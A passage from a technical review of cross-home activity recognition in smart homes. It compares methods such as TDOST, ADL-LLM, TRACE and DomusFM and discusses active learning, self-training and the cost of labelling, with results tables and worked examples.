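TRACE still relies on some hand-written knowledge. One of its rules labels the resident "out of home" if the last event came from an entrance sensor and no other sensor fires in the next three minutes. An installer has to mark the entrance sensors in each home, and a resident who talks to a neighbor on the doorstep for four minutes will count as out.

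## Describing sensors in words and pretraining on many homes

A language model can apply general knowledge about activities to a home only if it receives sensor events described in words. "M007 ON" has meaning only within one building, but "motion sensor in bedroom fired with value ON" could describe an event in almost any home. Some researchers use such sentences as input for a recognizer trained in a source home. Others give them to a language model and ask it to name the activity.

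### From sensor event to sentence

Thukral and colleagues call their 2024 method TDOST, short for "textual descriptions of sensor triggers". It works in four steps:

1. A template turns each event into a sentence that gives the sensor's type, room and value. Numbers become words, so a temperature of 24 becomes "twenty-four".
2. A pretrained sentence encoder converts each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. Its earlier training, on a billion pairs of related sentences, placed sentences with similar meanings close together. The encoder is "frozen", which means that its weights stay the same throughout.
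3. A recurrent network like the one in DeepCASAS reads the sequence of sentence vectors and picks an activity. Only this network learns from the source home's labels.
4. In the target home, somebody enters each sensor's type and room from the floor plan. The template then produces sentences for the new sensors, and the network labels them without further training.

Cook's room names already gave homes a common vocabulary in 2010. The encoder also measures how similar two descriptions are. If the source home has no pantry, a recognizer that treats rooms as separate categories learns nothing about pantry sensors. The encoder still gives "pantry" a vector, probably close to the one for "kitchen".

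The basic template also omits where a sensor is within a room, so two motion sensors in a bedroom, one above the bed and one by the closet, produce the same sentence. A second version adds details such as "near stove" and the time since the previous event. GPT-4 writes the sentences for two more versions, one with these time gaps and one without.

GPT-4 can add interpretations that a sensor event doesn't support. It described a bathroom motion sensor switching off early on a Thursday as "suggesting that the household was still embraced by sleep". But a motion sensor switches off only after it has been on, so somebody had probably just been in the bathroom.

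### TDOST in twelve transfers

The next table gives accuracy in percent for the same twelve transfers as the DeepCASAS results. The last column shows the highest score among the four versions of TDOST.

| Trained in | Tested in | DeepCASAS | Basic template | GPT-4 sentences and time gaps | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aruba | Milan | 50.5 | 67.6 | 75.8 | 75.8 |
| Aruba | Cairo | 50.9 | 65.7 | 63.5 | 66.4 |
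| Aruba | Kyoto7 | 34.6 | 42.0 | 48.3 | 51.9 |
| Milan | Aruba | 37.4 | 63.8 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| Milan | Cairo | 34.6 | 49.1 | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| Milan | Kyoto7 | 39.2 | 38.7 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Cairo | Aruba | 65.9 | 77.9 | 74.3 | 77.9 |
| Cairo | Milan | 68.9 | 60.3 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| Cairo | Kyoto7 | 53.8 | 47.3 | 43.9 | 47.3 |
| Kyoto7 | Aruba | 39.6 | 40.6 | 49.4 | 50.8 |
| Kyoto7 | Milan | 62.6 | 56.5 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
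| Kyoto7 | Cairo | 49.2 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 73.6 |
| Average | | 48.9 | 56.3 | 61.4 | 63.2 |

Thukral and colleagues count ten pairs in which TDOST beats DeepCASAS. TDOST loses on both accuracy and weighted F1 from Cairo to Kyoto7 and from Kyoto7 to Milan. From Cairo to Milan, its accuracy is slightly lower but its weighted F1 is higher.

The scores in the last column overstate how well the method would work in practice, because they come from the best version for each pair, picked after scoring all four with the target home's labels. An installer has to choose one version in advance. The version with GPT-4 sentences and time gaps has the highest average, 12.5 points above DeepCASAS.

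That is a large improvement, but the same version still does better in the home it was trained in. It scores 91.6 percent when trained and tested in Milan and 96.1 percent when trained and tested in Aruba. It scores 16 points lower in Milan when trained in Aruba, and 19 points lower in Aruba when trained in Milan, although the within-home scores may include some leakage and use a longer list of labels.

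### The same events in different words

Small changes in how the same sensor events are worded can have large effects on accuracy. For a model trained on Kyoto7 and tested on Cairo, adding time gaps and more precise locations to the template lowers accuracy from 66.3 to 55.2 percent. Using GPT-4's sentences without time gaps raises accuracy from 63.8 to 73.6 percent for a model trained on Milan and tested on Aruba, but lowers it from 77.9 to 64.3 percent for one trained on Cairo and tested on Aruba.

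The choice of encoder matters even more on average. When Thukral and colleagues replaced the original encoder, DistilRoBERTa, with the larger Sentence-T5, accuracy with the basic template rose by 8.6 points, compared with 3.3 points from using GPT-4's sentences. A larger classifier raised accuracy by about 7.5 points in ten of the pairs and lowered it slightly in the other two.

These results suggest that TDOST has room to improve. But choosing a template, an encoder and a classifier by their scores in the target homes still uses target labels. A stricter test would make these choices on some homes and report scores from others.

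TDOST also recognizes only activities that appear in both homes. Thukral and colleagues argue that their standard list covers the most relevant activities, but some pairs of homes share very few of them. A description of the sensor also can't correct for how people use the room, so an open-plan kitchen remains a problem.

Thukral and colleagues suggest that models trained on both images and text could replace the manual entry of the floor plan.

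### Asking a language model for the activity

A language model can also label activities without any training on sensor data, so it needs no source home. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Recognizers for Activities of Daily Living* (Civitarese, Fiori and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, ADL-LLM, which is "zero-shot" because it works in a new home without any labeled data.

ADL-LLM first converts events into states that have a start and an end, such as "the fridge door was open from 12:32 to 12:33". It then describes each fixed-length window in words, including states that began before the window or continue after it. In the example of the interrupted tea, suppose the kettle switches itself off at 08:12:30. The only event between 08:11 and 08:12 is the lifting of the phone, but the description of that minute would also mention that the kettle was on throughout. The language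 model would therefore receive evidence of both activities.

The program adds instructions to the description, sends both to the language model, and extracts a label from the answer. Civitarese and colleagues report that, on two public datasets, this approach recognized activities about as well as standard supervised methods, and sometimes better. They present the approach as an alternative to ontologies.

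The ADL-LLM paper also criticizes an earlier experiment with ChatGPT for assuming that many household items, even specific food ingredients, have sensors. ADL-LLM is designed for more ordinary sensors, but it still assumes that only one person lives in the home or that another program has already worked out who caused each event.

The number of such systems is growing. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (2025) cites six papers that use prompts to recognize household activities and notes that none offers explanations a non-expert could use.

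### Accuracy and cost without labels

Fiori and colleagues tested a published zero-shot method on 30-event windows, using Gemma 27B, a language model that can run on a single powerful graphics card. The method's weighted F1 was 0.56 in Milan and 0.48 in van Kasteren's House C. DeepCASAS, trained on 30 percent of the labeled training windows from the same homes, scored 0.57 and 0.40. General knowledge about activities therefore helped about as much as a considerable amount of labeling, at least for a network like DeepCASAS.

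The scores are still low, perhaps partly because "Other" depends on which activities the annotators chose to name, which a model can't infer from common sense. A larger language model might do better, and so might Gemma with a few labeled examples in its prompt, which Fiori and colleagues did not try.

Gemma needed 8 seconds per window and 18 gigabytes of memory. If the window moves forward one event at a time, the seven events in the Milan log from 08:35:09 to 08:35:26, a span of 17 seconds, would take 56 seconds to process. A system could label fewer windows to keep up, but the home would still need expensive hardware.

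Using an outside service avoids that expense but sends a record of when the resident sleeps, washes and goes out beyond the home. In *Thou Shalt Not Prompt*, Ploetz (2025) also warns about depending on such a service and about predictions changing when the provider updates its model. If the number of recognized meals fell after an update, a carer might think the resident was eating less.

Ploetz proposes comparing texts instead of prompting a language model. One part of the system writes a summary of the sensor data, and another writes a description of each activity. An encoder turns both into vectors. In its simplest form, such a system picks the activity whose description is most similar to the summary:

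ŷ = the activity *y* with the highest cos(e(summary), e(description of *y*)),

where e is the encoder and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Adding an activity then takes only a new description, so the source and target homes don't need to share a list of labels. The study covers six datasets. The approach avoids the risks of an outside service if the encoder runs in the home, but its labels may still depend on how somebody words the descriptions.

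### Benchmarks that a language model may have seen

The CASAS and van Kasteren recordings have been public for more than a decade, and many papers print labeled excerpts from them. The web text used to train a language model may include some of this material. The model's score on Milan could then partly reflect memorization, which would not help in a home whose recordings have never been published.

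How much this matters is unknown, and smart-home researchers seem to rarely test for it. The risk is probably greatest when a prompt contains original sensor names and dates. Rewriting events as sentences makes an exact match less likely. TDOST is less exposed than a prompted model because a network trained on the source home assigns the activity labels, and the language model only encodes or rewrites the events.

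A researcher could check for memorized data by giving a language model the first lines of a public log and testing whether it can continue them. The researcher could also change the dates and sensor names, which should not affect the score if the model is reasoning from the events. The best test uses a home recorded after the model's training ended. The studio apartment in the TRACE study comes close, but it provided only one day of data.

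### Correcting labels with the resident's routine

TRACE combines a trained recognizer with a language model. For ambient sensors, its first stage uses TDOST-style sentences and a recurrent network. For each minute, TRACE then collects the network's label, the rooms where sensors fired, the objects the resident used, and conditions such as temperature.

A language model receives ten minutes of this evidence at a time, along with a description of the home and the resident's habits, including the usual times and places of common activities. For each minute, the model returns a label, the strongest alternative and a short reason. A second prompt then revises these labels by joining short fragments, checking them against recent activities and comparing them with the resident's routine. It can also make a label more specific, such as by changing "cooking" in the morning to "preparing breakfast".

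*TRACE* scores the result by the share of time labeled correctly rather than the share of windows. Suppose a resident sleeps for eight hours, which produces 40 windows, and cooks for one hour, which produces 200. A recognizer that gets all the cooking right and all the sleep wrong is correct for 83 percent of the windows but only 11 percent of the time. The second figure is more useful to a service that reports how long people sleep.

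The next table gives results in percent for transfers from Aruba and Milan.

| Trained in | Tested in | TDOST accuracy | TRACE accuracy | TDOST macro F1 | TRACE macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aruba | Milan | 44.2 | 55.7 | 10.1 | 31.8 |
| Milan | Aruba | 28.2 | 55.8 | 14.6 | 47.3 |
| Aruba | Kyoto7 | 37.5 | 36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Milan | Kyoto7 | 16.5 | 38.7 | 7.2 | 18.7 |

TDOST's scores are far below the 75.8 and 77.2 percent that Thukral and colleagues reported for the first two transfers. The tests differ in their window boundaries and labels, among other things, so scoring by time explains only part of the gap. But a continuous timeline is closer to real use, and there TDOST's labels were wrong more than half the time.

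Since TRACE starts from a similar recognizer, the difference between the columns roughly measures the effect of the language model's corrections. The corrections nearly double accuracy in the transfer from Milan to Aruba. In the transfer from Aruba to Kyoto7, TDOST is slightly more accurate, but TRACE has a higher macro F1 and more than twice the weighted F1 (46.0 against 21.4 percent). TRACE also produces activities of more realistic length, but it is right only a little over half the time in the two easier transfers.

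Two recognizers did worse in Milan when trained there than when trained in Aruba. When *TRACE* trained them in Milan and tested them on continuous 20-day periods there, DeepCASAS was 15.7 percent accurate and TDOST 14.7 percent. Both reached about 44 percent in Milan after training in Aruba. If the resident slept eight hours a night, always answering "sleep" would be right about a third of the time, so the recognizers trained in Milan were probably mislabeling most of the sleep. TRACE reached 54.0 percent when trained and tested in Milan, which suggests that it mainly corrects long activities with few sensor events.

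In the within-home tests, the routine descriptions are statistics from the training days. A newly equipped home has no such record, so somebody would have to interview the resident, whose account may be incomplete or out of date.

Correcting labels to fit a routine may also hide behaviour that a carer needs to see. A resident with dementia who starts cooking at 3 a.m. breaks the routine, and TRACE's prompt discourages labels that don't fit the context unless the evidence for them is strong. The prompt also treats very short fragments as likely noise, though taking medicine may last less than a minute. A monitoring service should therefore also keep the uncorrected labels and compare them with the corrected ones.

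### Pretraining on six datasets and adapting to the seventh

DomusFM learns from sensor events in several homes before anyone labels data in the target home. Fiori and colleagues call it a foundation model, a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

DomusFM doesn't turn an event into one sentence. It encodes the household item, the sensor type and the room separately, using a small pretrained language model, and adds the sensor's status and the time. The hour *h* becomes pairs of numbers, the simplest of which is

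(sin(2πh/24), cos(2πh/24)).

This puts 11 p.m., at (−0.26, 0.97), close to 1 a.m., at (0.26, 0.97), and puts noon and midnight as far apart as possible. The network then combines each event's attributes and relates the event to the other 29 in its window.

Pretraining needs no activity labels. In the first stage, the program hides one attribute of some events, such as the room. In the second, it hides whole events. In both stages, the network learns to give the original window and its altered copy similar vectors, and to give other windows different ones. For a window with vector *z* and an altered copy with vector *z′*, the loss is

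−log [ exp(s(z, z′)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(z, zⱼ)/τ) ],

where s measures similarity, τ is a constant, and the sum covers the copy and the other windows in the same training batch. As an invented example, take τ = 0.1, a similarity of 0.6 to the copy, and similarities of 0.5 and 0.1 to two other windows. The fraction is then 0.73. If training raises the first similarity to 0.9, the fraction rises to 0.98 and the loss falls from 0.32 to 0.02.

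To keep the loss low, the network has to infer hidden details from the rest of the window, for example that a stove is probably in a kitchen. But the loss also pushes apart two windows from the same batch even when both show the resident making breakfast. Activity labels could prevent this, but pretraining doesn't use any.

The seven datasets are Milan, Aruba, van Kasteren's Houses A and C, Orange4Home, MuRAL and UCI B, which is another public recording of a real home. Each is the target once, with the model pretrained on the other six. The table gives weighted F1 with 5 percent and with 30 percent of the target's training labels.

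| Target | DeepCASAS, 5% | DomusFM without pretraining, 5% | DomusFM, 5% | DomusFM without pretraining, 30% | DomusFM, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Aruba | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| House A | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| House C | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Orange4Home | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| MuRAL | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
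| UCI B | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

All of these scores depend on labels from the target home, so they aren't comparable with TDOST's. Fiori and colleagues say that DomusFM doesn't yet work zero-shot. They also argue that merging every home's activities into one common list, as some zero-shot methods do, makes the task easier and weakens the test.

With 5 percent of the labels, DomusFM beats DeepCASAS by 0.20 on average. Pretraining accounts for 0.11 of that, and the network's design and its use of words account for the rest. Near-copies of training windows may have inflated the scores, but the comparison between DomusFM with and without pretraining is more reliable because both versions went through the same test. Pretraining on data unrelated to homes helped much less. Chronos-2, Amazon's general time-series model, did about as well as DeepCASAS with 5 percent of the labels.

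Five percent can also be a lot of labeling. Once a fifth of Aruba's 219 days are set aside for testing, five percent of the rest is about nine days' worth of labels, scattered over seven months. In House A, it is one day's worth, which may partly explain the low score there.

DomusFM is clearly more practical than prompting a large language model. On an inexpensive mini-computer, it needed less than 500 megabytes of memory and about 10 milliseconds per window. Adapting it with 5 percent of the labels took a few hours on the same machine, so the sensor data never had to leave the home.

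### How many homes are enough?

Six datasets are a small sample for learning how homes differ, and MuRAL adds less than a day of data. CASAS has recorded many more homes, but Fiori and colleagues used only two of them so that its sensors and layouts would not dominate the training data. They also left out van Kasteren's House B because its sensors lacked clear descriptions, and a method that relies on words can't use a home without a record of what each sensor detects.

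The shortage extends beyond ambient sensors. In *Foundation Models Defining A New Era In Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition*, Bian, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 132 papers on worn devices, radio signals and ambient sensors. They describe most datasets as small and specific to one setting, with inconsistent labels that make it harder to generalize between datasets. They still consider pretraining promising because it can use unlabeled data. Under their definition, a foundation model for activity recognition has to generalize across users, devices and environments, and seven datasets can't establish that a model does this for homes in general.

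Pretraining helps more with tasks that don't require activity names. Fiori and colleagues also had DomusFM predict which sensors would fire in the next 30 events, ignoring their order. With 5 percent of the target's data, pretraining raised the average F1 by 0.17, compared with 0.11 for recognizing activities. This task needs no annotator, because the sensors soon record the correct answers.

The pretrained network can also group similar windows without labels, but in Fiori and colleagues' plots the groups match the annotators' activities only after the network is trained with labeled data from the target home. In one Milan example, three windows from different days showed repeated movement in and near the bed around midday. Fiori and colleagues suggested the description "Moving in the bedroom around noon", which could mean a nap, making the bed or an illness.

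## Learning from the new home with few labels

Even a network pretrained on six datasets needs labels from the new home before it can name activities there. Some researchers have therefore given up on a recognizer that works everywhere and build one for each home after installation. Hiremath and Plötz support this approach in their 2023 article, arguing that homes and habits differ too much for an off-the-shelf system. The household then has to supply the labels or find someone who can.

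### What a label costs

Residents can label their own activities as they go, instead of relying on an expert. In Rashidi and Cook's apartments, an expert needed at least an hour to label each day of data. But residents who label for themselves have to stop every time they change activity. Alemdar, van Kasteren and Ersoy, in *Active Learning with Uncertainty Sampling for Large Scale Activity Recognition*, used month-long recordings from two homes, each with two residents and 20 sensors. The four residents made an average of 43, 30, 21 and 14 annotations a day. If each annotation took ten seconds, the busiest resident would spend about seven minutes a day on them, but would have to interrupt what they were doing 43 times.

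*Deriving Bespoke Human Activity Recognition Systems for Smart Homes* (Hiremath, 2025) warns that asking residents for labels causes frustration, mental effort and privacy concerns, which can lead them to stop using the system. Annotators can label the data from video afterwards, but the home then needs cameras, and someone has to store the video and synchronize it with the sensors.

### Which minutes to ask about

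Active learning reduces the number of labels by letting the program choose which windows to ask about. It usually picks those where the recognizer is least certain. One measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where p(y) is the probability the recognizer gives to activity *y*. If it gives cooking and washing up 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.47 bits. The program therefore asks about the first window.

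Alemdar and colleagues compare entropy with two simpler measures. One picks the window whose most likely activity has the lowest probability, and the other picks the window with the smallest gap between the two most likely activities. In their example with four activities, each measure chooses a different minute, shown in bold:

| Probabilities | Entropy (bits) | 1 − highest probability | Gap between top two |
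|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29, 0.24, 0.24, 0.23 | **1.994** | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| 0.28, 0.27, 0.24, 0.21 | 1.991 | **0.72** | 0.01 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.14 | 0.51 | **0.00** |

An answer about the third minute could teach the recognizer to separate two similar activities, such as shaving and brushing teeth. In the tests, the gap worked slightly better than the other measures and entropy slightly worse. Alemdar and colleagues suspect that entropy favors the time between activities, when all activities seem about equally likely, so many of the answers would be "nothing in particular".

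### A hundred answers a day

One study used a hidden Markov model to label each of the 1,440 minutes in a day. At the end of each day, the program chose some of that day's minutes, obtained their labels and retrained the model. When it requested 100 labels a day, in ten rounds of ten, it covered about 7 percent of the minutes and after a few days matched a model trained on labels for every minute. With one label a day, it did far worse.

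Alemdar and colleagues conclude that residents would face 30 to 75 percent fewer queries than if they labeled everything. That range fits a comparison of ten rounds of questions a day with the 14 to 43 annotations the residents originally made. But each round contains ten questions, so residents would give 100 answers a day, two to seven times as many as full annotation required. Merging neighboring minutes would help, since one answer such as "asleep from eleven to seven" could cover many questions, but the test counted each minute separately.

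The simulated answers also came from the residents' original labels, so the test did not account for memory errors at bedtime. To help people remember, the researchers built a web tool that shows which sensors were active at the time in question.

The 2026 tests of DomusFM measured labeling effort as a share of the training windows instead. A household can't work out from that share, or from a count of rounds, how many questions it will have to answer in the first week.

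### Confident and wrong

When the program requested very few labels, choosing examples at random sometimes worked better than choosing them by uncertainty, because the early model was too inaccurate to show which labels would help. A recognizer trained in another home can have the same problem while giving its predictions much higher confidence scores.

Suppose the invented recognizer from home A is moved to the open-plan home B, where the resident rarely cooks. When the kitchen sensor fires, the recognizer gives cooking a probability of 0.885, which has an entropy of 0.51 bits, but the true probability is 0.14. Suppose a hall sensor also fires in 20 windows a day, and the recognizer gives each activity a probability of 0.5 in those windows, which has an entropy of 1 bit. If the program asks the resident about the ten highest-entropy windows each day, all ten will be hall windows. Even if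 the resident answers every question correctly, the answers won't show that most of the program's "cooking" labels are wrong.

Asking about ten randomly chosen windows would reveal the problem on the first day. About six of them would contain kitchen motion, and the answer for about five of those would be "relaxing". A system that starts with a recognizer from another home should therefore ask about some windows at random, at least until the answers mostly agree with its predictions.

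### Starting from nothing

A new home can also start without any recognizer. In 2022, Hiremath, Nishimura and colleagues, in *Bootstrapping Human Activity Recognition Systems for Smart Homes from Scratch*, proposed a procedure with three phases:

1. In the cold phase, the program observes the home for two weeks without asking anything. It groups similar windows of 20 events into "action units", each a typical pattern of movement.
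2. In the warm phase, which also lasts two weeks, it looks for sequences of at least two action units that occur at least five times, and asks the resident what they are.
3. In the hot phase, it labels an activity whenever new data match one of these named sequences.

Having a resident name a recurring sequence is more efficient than having them label single minutes, because the name also applies to later occurrences. But the program keeps a sequence only if its occurrences belong to the same activity. One label isn't enough to check this, so the resident would probably have to label several occurrences of each sequence.

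The 2023 article places this procedure at the start of a recognizer's "lifespan", followed by regular updates and then the discovery of routines. *Maintenance Required* (Hiremath and Plötz, 2024) tested updates every two weeks but doesn't report how many questions the residents would have had to answer.

The system covers only the most prominent activities. In Aruba, it covers four of the 11 labeled activities: sleeping, working, preparing meals and relaxing. It does not cover eating. It covers three of six activities in Cairo and nine of 14 in Milan, although the paper's text lists only eight for Milan.

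The published results appear to give the average number of action units the system found in each activity. Dividing these by the activity's average length gives the following shares for the last test period in each home:

| Home and activity | Found by first model | Found after updates |
|---|---|---|
| Aruba, sleeping | 58% | 79% |
| Aruba, preparing meals | 47% | 62% |
| Milan, sleeping | 0% | 17% |
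| Milan, kitchen activity | 3% | 23% |
| Cairo, eating | 26% | 36% |
| Cairo, sleeping | 0% | 4% |

The updates help, but outside Aruba the system still misses most of each activity. Hiremath and Plötz attribute the difficulty in Milan partly to the pet, but some of the Milan figures are hard to explain. The first model found 85 percent of kitchen activity in the first test period and only 1 percent in the second, two weeks later. Habits rarely change that abruptly, so the test or the table may contain an error.

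The measure also ignores false alarms. A program that labeled the whole day "sleeping" would find 100 percent of the sleep.

### When a recognizer trains on its own labels

The updates in *Maintenance Required* need few new answers because they use self-training, in which a program trains on its own predictions as if they were labels. A neural network trains on the stretches that the first system recognized, then labels stretches that the first system left blank. Hiremath and Plötz assume that the original labels name the right activity, even if they start too late or end too early.

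The reported results include exceptions. The first system labeled meditation as "work", so the update had no separate label for meditation and could only train the network to classify it as work.

The kitchen example shows how self-training can make such an error permanent. In home B, the recognizer chooses between "cooking" and "relaxing" by kitchen motion alone and is more than 0.8 confident each time, so a rule that keeps only confident predictions would keep them all. Counting these labels gives the retrained model new probabilities:

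| | Before self-training | After one round | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of windows spent cooking | 30% | 63% | 10% |
| Sensor fires during cooking | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Sensor fires during relaxing | 5% | 0% | 60% |
| Probability of cooking, given motion | 0.885 | 1 | 0.14 |

The predicted labels stay the same, so accuracy remains at 45 percent while confidence rises to 100 percent. Entropy is now zero for every window, so a program that requests labels only for uncertain windows would request none.

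Self-training works better when the first labels are mostly right and the errors are random. In a new home, the errors are often systematic because they come from the floor plan or the resident's habits. A simple safeguard is to keep some of the resident's answers out of training and check accuracy against them after each round.

Combining several classifiers may also help if they make different errors. *XLearn* (Ye, Dobson and Zambonelli, 2018) uses an ensemble to learn activity labels across datasets with different sensors, and reports better accuracy on four smart-home datasets even with very little training data.

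### Asking the resident before the move

*A user-guided personalization methodology to facilitate new smart home occupancy* (Ali, Augusto and colleagues, 2022) describes READY, a system that gathers most of the resident's input before they move in. The process starts with an interview about daily routines. A developer then builds a virtual copy of the new home, in which a simulated resident follows the routine and triggers virtual sensors. The real resident watches and corrects mistakes. A program finds patterns in the simulated data and turns them into rules, such as switching on the bathroom light when the resident goes in.

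In the second stage, the program derives rules from recordings of the resident's old home. The developer explains any of these rules that the simulated set lacks, and the resident decides whether to adopt each one. This is sensible because some habits may not continue after the move. In a preliminary test with two people, the old data produced a rule for one of them, who left the house at 5 a.m., but that person said they wouldn't need it in the new home.

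The preliminary test also revealed gaps in the interviews. One participant had not mentioned sitting on the bed for five to ten minutes after waking up, and another had left out switching on the kettle before going to the bathroom.

Five people tried the full system with eight activities in a laboratory apartment at Middlesex University. Four found automation from the first day useful, and three thought the system responded within a reasonable time. Three people took part in the second stage, in which the system suggested one new service each for two of them and none for the third.

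These numbers are weak evidence about recognition in a new home. The "old home" data came from four weeks of activity in the same laboratory, so the layout and sensors were the same. Ali and colleagues report satisfaction, not recognition accuracy, and they repeated failed tests until the tests passed, for example after repairing a motion sensor. Twelve professionals, including five care assistants, also watched an online demonstration. The paper reports that 95 percent were confident in the system and one was unsure, but 11 out of 12 is 92 percent.

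### Learning new habits without forgetting old activities

An interview describes a routine at one point in time, so the recognizer has to keep learning afterward. But a neural network stores what it learns in the same weights, and training it only on recent data can overwrite what it learned about older activities. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. If a resident bakes only in December, a network updated every two weeks on recent data may no longer recognize baking a year later.

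Hiremath describes several remedies. Some limit how much the network's weights can change, and others assign new data to separate parts of the network. A third approach, replay, stores old examples and mixes them into each round of training. Much of this research assumes that data arrive in clearly marked tasks, but a home produces a continuous stream.

Reservoir sampling is a form of replay that doesn't need the data to be marked off into tasks. With room for *k* examples, the program stores the *n*th one with probability k/n and deletes a random old one to make space. Every example so far is then equally likely to be in memory, so few examples of rare activities are kept. Medication makes up 1.4 percent of the Milan data, so a memory of 100 examples would hold one or two of it on average, and about a quarter of the time it would hold none. iCaRL avoids this by reserving space for each activity,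 but that requires labels.

Replay can also preserve outdated information. After a resident moves the couch, the stored examples of relaxing still come from the sensor above its old position. The program needs to discard those examples but keep the ones of baking, and without new labels it has little basis for deciding which examples are outdated.

Active learning has a related weakness, because the minutes it selects for labeling may leave out a change in the resident's behavior. For one resident, the model trained on selected minutes did better than the one trained on all of them. Alemdar and colleagues suggest that the selected minutes happened to exclude a temporary change, such as a few evenings on a different couch. They acknowledge that a program could miss a lasting change in the same way, so they recommend asking questions continuously, not just after installation. They also describe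 a laboratory study in which, after a change of layout, active learning restored nearly the same performance using 20 percent of the new training data. Even with fewer labels to provide, the household has to keep answering for as long as it uses the system.

### When the resident can't answer

Residents with dementia may be unable to report their own activities accurately. Someone who forgot to eat lunch may say they ate it because they usually do, and the recognizer would then learn to label a lack of kitchen activity at noon as lunch.

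Alemdar and colleagues suggest that authorized relatives or care staff could answer the questions through the web tool. They also cite a test in which ten people who had not taken part in the recordings labeled activities from the sensor data. These outsiders were right 70 percent of the time in one home and 64.5 percent in the other, while residents were right up to 95 percent of the time. At those rates, outsiders answering 100 questions a day would get 30 to 36 wrong.

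The outsiders did best on activities done in a fixed place, such as sleeping, showering and preparing meals. They had more trouble with watching television and reading. A recognizer is probably also least certain about activities without a fixed place, so active learning would send outsiders the questions they are worst at. Their error rate on those questions could be higher than their average error rate.

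The main simulations used only correct answers, so they don't measure the effect of wrong ones. Alemdar and colleagues describe a study by Zhao and colleagues in which a standard form of active learning failed because paid online annotators gave too many wrong labels. Zhao and colleagues improved the results with a method designed for unreliable answers.

A relative who knows the resident's habits would probably label activities better than a stranger, but may be there for only part of the day. A visiting carer can reliably report what happened during the visit, but the sensors record two people during that time.
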